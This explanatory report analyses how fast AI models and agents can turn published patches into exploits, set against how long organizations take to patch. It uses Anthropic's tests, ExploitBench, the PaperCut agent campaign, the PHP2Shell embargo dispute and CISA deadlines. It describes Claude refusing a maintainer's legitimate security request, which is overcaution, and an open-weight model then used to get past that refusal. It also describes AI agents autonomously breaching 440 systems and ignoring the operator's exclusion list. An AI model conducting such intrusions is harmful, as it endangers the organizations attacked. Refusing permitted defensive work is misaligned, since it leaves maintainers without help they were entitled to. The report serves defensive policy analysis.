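Anthropic's results don't fully support its conclusion that one person with no special expertise can now turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. The Windows crashes took an afternoon and a few thousand dollars, but the Windows exploits cost several times as much and covered only eight of 21 flaws. The Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. The person would also need a test setup like the one Anthropic's specialists built, and access to a model that wasn't on sale.

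But whether an exploit takes one hour or twelve, building it is still much faster than rolling out the patch. Microsoft's automatic update service for companies typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's machines, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in making them look powerful, so a second test is useful. *ExploitBench* (2026) used 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs websites' code in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and kept all the normal defenses on. An unreleased model, which the benchmark doesn't name, used 18 of the flaws to run code of its choosing. Public models reached the patched code for nearly every flaw, but most stalled before causing a crash or soon after. Only one public model got close to full control, and it did so with only one flaw.

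The success rates for full control are 44% in ExploitBench, 44% in Anthropic's Firefox test and 38% in its Windows test. If the unnamed model in ExploitBench is Mythos Preview, all three results come from one model and are weaker evidence about AI in general. The targets were also unusually hard, because Google, Mozilla and Microsoft have spent years making flaws in these programs difficult to exploit. Few business programs have had nearly as much attention. For software like Tallybox, where a single malformed request may be enough to gain full control, the rate is probably well above 40%.

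These rates are also probably out of date already. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.5 could crash the engine with only two of the 18 flaws, while the later Opus 4.8 could do so with 11. The public models ran with their safeguards off, so an ordinary Anthropic customer would have got less help than the table suggests. But safeguards offer little protection when attackers use open-weight models.

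Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and many IT departments let such flaws wait. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of the 14, and it took full control with one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category. Microsoft's ratings reflect how much effort a human specialist would need. A crash is not yet a working exploit, so the ratings may still help rank flaws, but they are a weaker reason than before to leave one unpatched for a month.

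### When a rumour is enough

Each of these tests began with a published patch or description of the flaw. An experience that the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy had in August 2026 suggests attackers can begin earlier. Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a free library that programs written in OCaml use to communicate over the web. A private report of a flaw in cohttp had arrived the week before. Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found the flaw, which let outsiders request files that a server should keep private.

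In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) says that before studying the proposed fix, he asked his own copy of Claude to look for similar problems in the affected code. Claude refused on security grounds, because he wasn't part of Anthropic's program giving selected defenders fuller access. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, found several related flaws. His agent then wrote an exploit that worked on a local test server in under a minute.

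Madhavapeddy then posted the fix publicly so that other programmers could check it. Those checks normally take a few days, and the release follows a week or two later. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that matched the pattern of the flaw. He concluded that anyone who had heard roughly what the problem was could have exploited it before the patch came out.

The under-a-minute exploit is solid evidence, although only for a very simple kind of flaw. The probes are harder to interpret because automated scanners have been sending websites requests of this type for decades, and some would probably have arrived that day anyway. Comparing their number with an ordinary day's would help show whether programs watching the code repository had sent them. Madhavapeddy's agent also had more to work with than the word "rumour" suggests, since it had information about which code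 to search and what sort of mistake to look for.

Directions of that kind help a lot. Madhavapeddy notes that in the 2024 test by Fang and colleagues, the GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of the flaws when it had their published descriptions and 7% when it didn't. The test had only 15 flaws, so those percentages represent 13 flaws and one flaw. Models have improved greatly since then and now find many flaws without a description, but a hint still narrows their search.

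Other cases from 2026 fit the same pattern. Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night after learning only that something was coming. When researchers said publicly that they had found a serious flaw in Fastjson, a library for handling data, other people started looking for it. According to PentesterLab, working exploits appeared before the researchers had published their full account. In May a programmer agreed with the makers of Linux distributions, which are packaged versions of the operating system, to keep a flaw secret for five days. Someone else who had found the same kind of flaw published details within hours. A similar Linux flaw had become public a week earlier and may have served as the hint.

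People sometimes find the same flaw without a hint. Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report that an online store's checkout could be tricked into charging nothing. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's programming language Go, goes further than Madhavapeddy in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He argues that keeping a report confidential now protects users much less, because attackers can use their own models to look for flaws. He also says that models produce many suspected flaws that turn out to be harmless, and that attackers probably have as much trouble sorting through them as maintainers do, which favors defenders. A rumour helps attackers with this problem because they can use it to decide which suspected flaws are worth investigating.

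In open-source projects, a fix is often public before users can install it. For the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's test, Mozilla released the corrected browser a median of 19 days after the fix appeared in its public code. Mythos Preview could have finished its first exploit on the first of those days.

*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) includes a comment from the programmer Simon Willison, who thinks such quick discovery looks incompatible with how open-source projects currently use embargoes. Willison calls for new procedures but doesn't say what they should be. If this is right, Wong's 30 minutes may be too long an estimate for some flaws, since attackers could have an exploit before the patch window opens.

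### From a working exploit to a break-in

A laboratory exploit works on a machine the researcher has set up, but an attacker has to reach someone else's machine first and then make the exploit work there. All 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the computer, for instance after tricking an employee into opening a file. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's engine rather than the complete browser, so an attacker would normally have to combine them with other exploits to get from a web page to the rest of the computer.

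Exploits are also less reliable outside the laboratory. Organizations run different versions with different settings, and an exploit that works in the laboratory may crash a real server, which stops the attack and alerts the staff. The laboratory machine also has no one watching it. A company may have software that blocks unfamiliar programs, or it may keep its web server separate from its customer records, so that a working exploit gets the intruder very little. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection all take time and resources. They argue that scarce skill limited writing the exploit more than it limited the other steps, which is plausible, and if so the other steps are easier to buy or automate.

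Cases from outside the laboratory give a better idea of the total time. Someone tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, an open-source tool for working with data, nine hours after the advisory appeared, though nobody had published demonstration code. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours. Madhavapeddy cites both as signs that attackers now generate exploits automatically, but the timings alone aren't enough to tell whether they used AI, because a skilled person could have written an exploit for an easy flaw in nine hours.

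The PaperCut attack in August is clearer, because AI agents did the work. Ezra and Zhang report that the agents went from an empty workspace to the first victim in under four hours, including the time spent building a test lab and getting a list of targets. This is probably the best available figure for the whole job, although the flaws had already been public for four days when the agents started. Four hours is much longer than 30 minutes, but the difference doesn't matter in practice to an organization that needs a week to install a patch.

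News reports also give figures in minutes for "breakout time", which is easily mistaken for the time to exploit. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine he breaks into to a second one on the same network. It is measured from the break-in, regardless of when the patch came out. If the criminal who broke into the first Tallybox customer on May 15 reached the company's payroll server half an hour later, the breakout time would be 30 minutes, even though the company had had four days to install the patch. Faster patching might have kept the criminal out, but once he was inside, only quick detection or a barrier between the two servers could have protected the payroll.

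## What did the attacks of autumn 2026 show?

A 24-hour patch deadline would have stopped the best-documented AI attack of the season, the campaign against PaperCut at the start of September. It would not have helped in the first days of the PHP case in October, because people were trying to exploit the flaws before a patch existed.

### PaperCut: a slow start and a fast attack

PaperCut is a program that schools and companies use to track and charge for printing. On August 27, 2026, its maker published an advisory about two flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. These versions have full rights over the Windows server by default, and most are connected to the system that holds the organization's user accounts. An intruder who takes over the print server is therefore well placed to get further into the organization's network.

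The fullest account comes from GreyNoise, a security company that runs a worldwide network of decoy servers. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's address since early July, when somebody was using it to attack firewalls and other equipment from several makers. The company thinks the operator, a person or group, probably speaks Russian. The operator used Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, to run hundreds of agents on a model from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight model Madhavapeddy used. Because the agents didn't use OpenAI's own models, the safeguards built into those models didn't apply.

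The times below are from GreyNoise's log, in UTC.

| Event | Time | Since work began |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut publishes its advisory | August 27 | |
| Operator creates an empty workspace | August 31, 14:45 | 0 |
| First list of possible targets | 15:18 | 34 minutes |
| Exploits written and under test | 15:55 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| First break-in, in Australia | 18:40 | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| Control of the first victim's whole network | 21:00 | 6 hours 15 minutes |
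| Mass campaign starts; 11 organizations in 26 seconds | September 1, 08:30 | 17 hours 45 minutes |
| 78 organizations | 09:30 | 18 hours 45 minutes |
| More than 223 PaperCut systems | 23:12 | 32 hours 27 minutes |
| Last break-in; at least 440 systems in all | September 2, 15:46 | 49 hours |

The work began with the steps described earlier for Tallybox. The operator downloaded the advisory and the versions of PaperCut from before and after the patch, and searched for published exploits. The agents compared the two versions, wrote exploits and tried them on patched and unpatched servers in Africa. GreyNoise doesn't count these tests as break-ins. After 80 minutes the software paused for the operator's permission to continue. The agents also practiced stealing passwords on a laboratory network they had built with eight fake employees.

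Much of the speed came from preparation. On the evening of August 31 the agents put together a separate set of tools for each target, and the next morning hundreds of sessions started at once. The agents took 31 hours to get through all 440 systems, though at the pace of the first 26 seconds they would have finished in about 17 minutes.

GreyNoise linked the systems to 395 named organizations in 48 countries. Almost half of the systems were in education, probably because schools and universities are PaperCut's main customers. The agents collected passwords or other login details from 280 of the 440 systems, but took control of the whole network at only 12 organizations. At one American high school, they did so within seven minutes of first getting access. The other networks weren't necessarily well defended, because the operator left many of them alone for days, and GreyNoise may have stopped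 watching before he came back to them.

### Would a 24-hour deadline have been enough?

GreyNoise gives the date of the advisory but not the hour, so if the patch came out with the advisory, customers had between 3.8 and 4.8 days to install it before the first break-in. A deadline of 24 hours, or even three days, would have been shorter than every time in the table. A week would have been too slow for all 440 systems, since the last was broken into on September 2.

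This holds only if the 24 hours are counted from the advisory. Some organizations wait for a confirmed attack before they rush to patch, and for them 24 hours would have been too long. Even if they had learned of the break-in in Australia immediately, their deadline would have been 18:40 on September 1, ten hours after the mass campaign began.

The four days were also a matter of luck. The operator's workspace was empty until August 31, and nothing in GreyNoise's account suggests that he needed the delay. If he had begun the same work when the advisory came out, the first break-in would have followed in under four hours and the mass campaign in under 18. At least 78 organizations would have been breached more than five hours before a 24-hour deadline. GreyNoise's timeline also has no entries between 21:00 and 07:00, when he was probably asleep. Without that gap, the mass campaign could have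 started within eight hours.

Even in that case, Wong's figure of 30 minutes would have been much too pessimistic. After half an hour, the agents didn't yet have a list of targets, let alone an exploit.

Installing the patch after a break-in would have closed the flaw but not removed the intruder, who might already have had the organization's passwords and an account of his own. One of the three routes that the agents used to take over a whole network relied on two flaws from 2021, so an organization that had fixed those flaws would have closed that route even if it was late with PaperCut's patch. At least one attack failed because the target was behind Cloudflare's web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests before they reach the server.

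### What the agents contributed

AI's role is better established in this campaign than in any other attack of the season, because GreyNoise's log covers everything from the download to the last victim. But that doesn't mean the campaign required AI. A skilled criminal could have written the exploits in four days, and one ordinary script can attack hundreds of servers with the same exploit. The agents probably made more difference in work that varies from victim to victim, such as finding a way from the print server to the rest of the network. They also found and fixed a bug in their own tools on the afternoon of September 1, while the campaign was running.

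A second firm, Blackpoint Cyber, recovered files from an attack on PaperCut and reached a similar view. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes an AI assistant that kept notes between sessions on what it had finished and what was holding it up. The firm found that AI helped manage the campaign as well as write code. The software named in these files differs from that in GreyNoise's, so they could belong to another operator, which would mean that more than one attacker was working this way.

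The agents were not entirely reliable. The operator had given them a list of 28 countries to leave alone, starting with Russia and China, but by GreyNoise's count, 20 of the 440 systems were in countries on the list, including nine in South Africa and one in China. Some of the African systems may be left over from early tests, before the agents applied the list. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents didn't follow the list in the other cases. Such mistakes could draw the attention of governments that a criminal wants to avoid.

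### PHP: the flaw that waited two years

AI's main part in the PHP case was finding the flaws. Both flaws, which the press calls PHP2Shell, were in code that nearly every request to a PHP website passes through. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that PHP's developers saw the first signs in 2024, during its first outside security audit in years. A developer fixing one of the auditors' findings noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory when it ran out. Nobody knew a practical way to use this in an attack. Every fix the team considered had a drawback, such as breaking older programs, and the team made decisions by consensus. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

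In 2026 AI-assisted researchers took 12 days to show how serious the problem was. Calif began its audit on July 30 and on August 11 reported a way to take over a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day, and by August 24 the security company Wiz had found more ways to exploit it. It is hard to tell how much of this work the models did, because Calif's researchers had years of experience writing exploits by hand and credited an outside researcher with the original discovery. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it doesn't credit that scan with finding the flaw.

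Chainguard's experience is better evidence of what a model can do by itself. Mowshowitz quotes Lorenc as saying that on the night of October 16 his company simply prompted the model to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP. However, Chainguard used its own software around the model and knew there was something to find.

The Foundation had planned to release the patch on October 22. At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one of the people responsible later came forward and said they hadn't known the information was restricted. The Foundation moved the release up by a day. It couldn't release the patch immediately because the companies and volunteers who turn PHP's source code into installable packages hadn't finished.

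Chainguard published its fixed builds at 07:41 UTC on October 21. The official release was due at 14:00. It came out at 13:40, according to a statement by the European Union's cybersecurity agency cited in EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Anyone who wanted to study the fix could therefore start almost exactly six hours before the official release. For nearly 23 hours after the catalogue numbers appeared, it was public knowledge that PHP had a critical flaw, but most of its users had no patch.

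### When did the attempts on PHP begin?

Published accounts put the first attempts anywhere from four days to a few hours before the patch. The earliest date comes from Amazon, which saw an attempt on October 17. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes it as a single attempt. (RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run one's own programs on somebody else's server.) Amazon's decoys caught other attempts 12 hours before the fix, on the night of October 20, after the catalogue numbers had leaked and Calif's video had circulated. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reported on the day of the release that other security companies had also seen attempts before it. Large-scale activity did not start until shortly after the patches came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation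 Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

These dates are consistent if there was an isolated attempt on October 17, a first wave after the leak and a much larger one after the release. The isolated attempt is hard to explain because the public didn't know about the flaw yet. Whoever made it may have heard a rumor, as Chainguard had the day before, or found the flaw independently. It could also have been a test by one of the companies that knew about the embargo, which eventually included close to 100 vendors.

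People disagree about whether any of the early attempts could have worked, and this was the main argument over Chainguard's decision. Barnes (2026) sets out both sides in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Lorenc said that by Tuesday night, October 20, several security vendors had confirmed exploits in use. Nils Adermann, a member of the PHP Foundation's board, replied that the vendors had reported only probing and attempts, and that nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the release. Barnes sides with Adermann and argues that, because someone is always probing, an embargo couldn't last if probing were enough to end it.

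Adermann's version is probably closer to the truth. The Foundation's team examined several supposed exploits that circulated that evening and found that none worked. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, looked at others posted on social media. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that several of these worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP. But an attacker with a working exploit had good reason not to post it, and Chainguard said it had built one with little effort. The failure to find a working exploit in public is therefore weak evidence that nobody had one.

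*Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes the PHP team's October 20 notice, in which the team reserved the right to publish the release early if there was evidence of active exploitation. Lorenc and the Foundation disagreed about whether that condition had been met and who was entitled to decide. Lorenc says he told the group immediately, while Adermann says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team.

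None of these accounts shows that the people attacking PHP used AI. Some probably did, given how quickly Chainguard's model found the flaw, but Calif's video and the fixed builds would also have helped a human expert.

### What faster patching could have done for PHP

Before October 21, PHP users could not have protected themselves by patching faster. The PHP team could have protected them by settling on a fix in 2024 or 2025, before AI made the flaw easy to find. After the release, a site that updated within the hour avoided most of the large-scale activity, while one that took the full 24 hours was exposed during the busiest part of it. InfoQ reports that many server administrators spent that day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fixed package and how to confirm that it was installed.

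Some site owners chose to go offline instead. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took down hundreds of websites on October 21. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and the bookmarking service Pinboard closed for the day. These were precautions and shouldn't be counted as successful attacks. The Internet Archive also faced attacks, and here too AI shortened the defenders' work. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said that staff saw the attacks soon after the announcement, used Claude to write fixes for the Archive's older versions of PHP, and tested the fixes with simulated attacks before bringing the site back.

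The Archive had to make its own fixes because the official ones covered only PHP 8.2 and later. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a service that examines suspicious files, which found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, showed a version that the PHP project no longer supports. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. The second figure may be much higher partly because many servers don't reveal their version and partly because many owners never install available patches. The PHP team helped arrange fixes for some unsupported versions, but a shorter deadline doesn't help protect a server if its owner isn't maintaining it.

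Barnes (2026), in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports the PHP team's warning that every installation that answers web requests was affected and that measures other than updating gave only partial protection. But the team had given firewall companies such as Cloudflare the details in advance, so that they could filter out attacks on sites that were slow to patch.

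### PHP again in November

The same mistake could occur in many places in PHP's code, and Dusch had said in October that missing even one would be a problem. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP patched seven more critical flaws on November 19, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete. A site that had updated within minutes in October was therefore still partly exposed for four weeks, and its owners had to update again.

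Another flaw, in the feature that shows how much of a file a visitor has uploaded, had been public for most of that time. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that it became known two days after the October patches. The November release that was due to fix it was still 27 days away. Owners had no patch to install during those days, but they could switch the feature off, and anyone who had followed all the advice of October 21 had already done so. Dusch considered the flaw minor compared with the first two because an attack would work only under very particular conditions.

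The November release is evidence of a growing number of flaws, not of a growing number of attacks. By then, AI had been adding to the PHP team's work for months. Between July 1 and mid-October, before the release of the two critical fixes, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

### The wider counts

Single cases can't show whether attacks increased overall. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate of fewer than seven. The PHP flaws can't explain the increase, because the 16 days ended before the first known attempt to exploit them.

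The increase is too large to be chance, but part of it may reflect how breaches are reported. If criminals break into one company that stores data for a hundred others, all hundred may have to report it. Organizations also report some breaches long after they happen. Many of the Japanese cases are thought to involve AI, but this is much less certain than it is for PaperCut, where GreyNoise can point to a log of what the agents did. We can't tell how many of the 830 a faster patch would have prevented without knowing how many began with an unpatched flaw rather than, for example, a stolen password.

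On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). This is good evidence that attackers with AI are interested in such systems, but it doesn't show how many power stations or waterworks were broken into, because targeting includes failed attempts. The technology outages of November can't be counted as attacks, because nobody has established that there was an attacker.

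On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. It judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

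The PaperCut campaign fits this description well. The operator used a cheap model and flaws that already had a patch, and a standard firewall defeated the agents at least once. PHP fits it less well, since even a careful organization had no patch on October 20. The agency's "good practice" also covers much more than patching quickly. The agents could break into the 395 organizations only because their print servers were reachable from the internet, and many schools could have kept theirs off it.

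## Why can't organizations patch within a day?

An organization with its own IT staff can usually install one urgent patch within a day, as some website owners did with the PHP fixes on October 21. It can't do this for every patch on every machine, because too many patches arrive and each one goes through a series of steps that involve more waiting than work. The Tallybox patch took 29 days to reach the wholesaler's server. Perhaps a few hours of that was work, and the rest was spent waiting for the company's monthly update date.

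### From release to a protected machine

Someone first has to learn that the patch exists. Adobe publishes patches on Microsoft's Patch Tuesday, Oracle a week later, and PHP every four weeks on a Thursday. Farquhar (2026), who has spent almost 25 years finding and fixing vulnerabilities in corporate networks, admits in *Why Johnny Can’t Patch* to learning only in November that Oracle had moved from quarterly to monthly updates this year. The monthly updates aren't cumulative, so a customer who missed October's has to install it as well as November's. Software can collect suppliers' notices within minutes if the organization has a complete list of the products it uses.

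Few software inventories are complete, because products contain other makers' code. On October 21 the makers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, patched a flaw in the part that unpacks data in a compression format called Brotli. *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (Rojas, 2026) reports that attackers later used the flaw. An administrator who searches the company's inventory for Brotli will probably find nothing, because it came inside Node.js. If Node.js came inside another product, the company usually has to wait for that product's maker to release a new version. The flaw is dangerous only where a program unpacks Brotli data that an outsider can supply, and inventories rarely show which programs do. Scanners can find many embedded components, and some suppliers publish a list of what their products contain, but neither method finds everything.

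Next, someone decides how urgent the patch is. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes ratings that help, including one for whether an attacker could automate the whole attack. When the agency tightened its patching rules in June 2026, those ratings covered only 45.8% of catalogued flaws, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Staff have to assess the rest themselves or buy ratings from a company such as VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, which advertises 90% coverage. Software can match ratings to machines in seconds, but only the organization can find out which of its machines are reachable from the internet. Even government agencies find this hard. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that many had blocked the addresses from which CISA scans their networks for exposed machines.

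Staff test a patch by installing it on a copy of the real system and checking that routine tasks still work, for example that Tallybox still sends invoices and the accounting program can still read them. A company with good automatic tests may need an hour. Many older systems have no such tests, so an employee has to test them by hand, and some faults appear only at the end of the month or when thousands of customers log in at once. Selden sensibly recommends using AI to speed up testing, but somebody still has to know what the old system is supposed to do.

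Approving a patch takes little work but can take days. If patches arrive on random days, a change board that meets once a week adds an average of three and a half days. Managers can remove most of this delay without new technology by approving some patches in advance, such as any patch for a flaw that attackers are using against internet-facing servers.

Many patches also require a restart. If a company runs its shop on one server, a restart closes the shop, so the company waits for a quiet night to install the patch. A company with two servers can update one while the other serves customers. Microsoft offers some business customers "hotpatches", which update Windows while it is running, so it needs fewer restarts.

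Installation is the easiest step to automate, but some machines always miss the patch, such as laptops that are switched off or servers with full disks. A second scan then confirms that the old version is gone. If attackers were already using the flaw, staff should also check whether anyone broke in before the patch arrived. Federal agencies must now do this for the most dangerous flaws. IANS Research expects this check to mean searching logs for known traces of an attack, and considers reporting the patching simple by comparison.

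### Machines that can't simply take the patch

Organizations can't always restart equipment when they want to patch it. The computers that control a chemical plant may have to run until the next planned shutdown, which can be months away, because stopping the process is expensive and restarting it can be dangerous. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to check that the patch doesn't affect the images, and then for a gap between patients. Automation does little to shorten these delays, because they come from the physical process or from safety checks.

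Other products have no patch because their makers no longer support them. The owner then has to upgrade or replace the product, which changes much more than a patch does and needs more testing. On a Friday in November 2026, CISA ordered agencies to fix a flaw in Cisco Expressway, a gateway for video and voice calls, by the following Monday. According to ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days to Shut the Cisco Expressway Hole* (2026), owners of version 14 or earlier had to move to a newer release, and Cisco listed no workaround.

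Suppliers sometimes postpone the end of support for old software. Microsoft planned to stop updating Windows 10 in October 2025, but it added a free year after customers objected and has since added another, to October 2027 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). The extensions protect people who are still moving to a newer system, but they also let others delay the move again.

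### How long does patching take?

The most widely quoted figures on patching come from Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, whose 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organizations during 2025. They cover only flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which organizations have the most reason to fix. CyberScoop reports that organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

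Verizon's data comes partly from Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives Qualys's own median time from detection to fix as nine days, the same as a year earlier. Verizon's median is 43 days, probably because it measures the time until an organization has dealt with a flaw everywhere, while Qualys seems to count each flaw on each machine separately. A company with 500 vulnerable machines could fix half of them within nine days and still need 43 to fix the last.

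Patching got faster from 2022 to 2024 and then slowed. In 2024, 27% of Qualys's cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. In 2025 the share was 35%, about the same as in 2023. About 9% of cases, or roughly 47 million, showed no sign of a fix. These figures may make organizations look faster than they are, because the 28 days start with CISA's listing, which can come weeks after the patch.

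Organizations slowed down even though they did more work. The number of cases in Qualys's data rose 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. If the percentages fixed within 28 days apply to those totals, organizations fixed about 216 million cases in that time in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025. That is a 59% increase, which is less than the growth in cases. Some of that growth may reflect Qualys scanning more machines. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, cites a smaller increase in Verizon's data, where the median organization had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before.

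Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, meaning a limit on the speed of any process that depends on human judgment, approvals and maintenance windows. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can overcome it. That conclusion favors Qualys, which sells automated patching. Four years of data are also weak evidence for a fixed limit, especially since organizations got faster in two of those years. But the data suggest that hiring a few more people won't get a large organization from 43 days to one.

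AI-assisted attackers didn't cause the slowdown either. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. That surge has brought many more patches, so the 2026 figures could well be worse.

Farquhar spent four years doing nothing but patching a system for the US Air Force. He fixed about 900,000 vulnerabilities and missed one deadline, by less than a day, but he still took about 21 days on average. He might have been faster with shorter deadlines, but few companies have anyone who patches full time.

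### What the US government requires

On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets new patching deadlines for civilian federal agencies. Under the previous rules, agencies had 14 days to fix most newly catalogued flaws, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). The deadline now depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Can someone outside the agency's network reach the vulnerable machine?
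- Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the flaw give an attacker total control of the system, and not just partial control?

If the answer to three or more of these questions is yes, the agency has three days to patch the flaw, CISA's Chris Butera explained in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. For other flaws, the deadline is 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. Tenable, a security company, describes a stricter rule for catalogued flaws, which gives agencies three days to patch any that allow total control of a machine, even one that outsiders can't reach. An agency can get a later deadline for some flaws by taking the machine off the internet.

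Agencies must meet these deadlines from December 7, 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for government use. FedRAMP stresses that the deadlines are maximums. It also calls its older practice of monthly scans insufficient. After March 7, 2027, it will withdraw certification from cloud services that haven't adopted its new rules.

The deadlines run in calendar days, so weekends and holidays count. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of exploited N-able bug as company restores email platform* that CISA listed a flaw in an email filter on the Monday before Thanksgiving and set the deadline for Thanksgiving Day. IANS Research considers the new deadlines shorter than those of most mature companies.

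Even so, CISA gave agencies three days to patch instead of 24 hours because it believed they could manage three, Butera said. He also said that agencies can't take weeks to fix flaws that attackers can exploit automatically. The rule is practical partly because it applies to few cases. In CISA's first analysis, at one large agency, only 1% of cases needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

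For a flaw that attackers are already using, the three days start when CISA adds it to the catalogue, which may be long after the patch came out. Three products patched on October 21 show how much the start date matters. The PHP date comes from *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

| Product | Patch released | Federal deadline | Days from patch to deadline |
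|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | October 21 | October 29 | 8 |
| Node.js | October 21 | November 10 | 20 |
| Cisco Expressway | October 21 | November 23 | 33 |

An agency that waited for CISA each time could have met all three deadlines and still left Expressway unpatched for a month. The PaperCut attackers broke into their first victim four days after the advisory and would have finished before any of these deadlines.

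### Why the backlog grows

Microsoft patched 1,413 flaws in October 2026, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*. That was more than the 1,261 it patched in all of 2020, the record year before 2026. Selden gives 1,093 for November. Krebs notes that September's total of nearly 1,000 was about ten times the normal monthly load, and that Microsoft credits language models with finding so many flaws.

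These counts exaggerate the extra installation work. Farquhar recalls that 25 years ago a Windows patch generally fixed one bug, while today one often fixes hundreds, so an administrator doesn't install 1,413 patches on each computer. But combined patches are harder to test, because staff can't install the one fix they urgently need and leave out hundreds of other changes that might break something.

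A backlog grows whenever patches arrive faster than staff can install them, even if the difference is small. If a company can install 100 patches a week and 120 arrive, 1,040 are waiting after a year. If the staff take them in order of arrival, a new patch then waits more than ten weeks, even though each patch takes no longer to install than before. The wait gets longer every week until the company hires people, automates some steps or stops using some of its software.

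Ranking patches doesn't shorten this queue, but it changes what is in it. If about one new patch a week fixes a flaw that attackers are using, the staff can install that one first, usually on the day it arrives. The thousand patches left waiting are then mostly for flaws that nobody has attacked. Of the flaws Microsoft patched in October, only one was known to be under attack, as Cisco Talos found in the report summarized by gHale (2026), in *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities*. (Talos counted two more flaws than Kovacs.)

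This method can fail because evidence of an attack may come too late, as it would have in the PaperCut campaign. Attackers may also have had a head start on another October flaw, in Microsoft's .NET Framework, because its details became public before the patch.

Abbasi finds that the organizations with the best results predict which flaws attackers will want and fix them days or weeks before CISA lists them. In 2025 organizations fixed 63.7 million cases before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of cases grew faster, so the share they fixed in advance fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. CISA's four questions are a compromise between prediction and evidence, since a flaw can get the three-day deadline before anyone has used it.

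### What would 30 minutes change?

Wong's figures describe how soon attackers strike. What they mean for an organization depends on how soon it patches. Exposure time combines the two:

exposure time = max(0, installation time − exploit time)

Both times are measured from disclosure. The "max" makes the exposure time zero, rather than negative, for a machine patched before the exploit exists. For the Tallybox wholesaler, the exposure time is 29 − 3 = 26 days.

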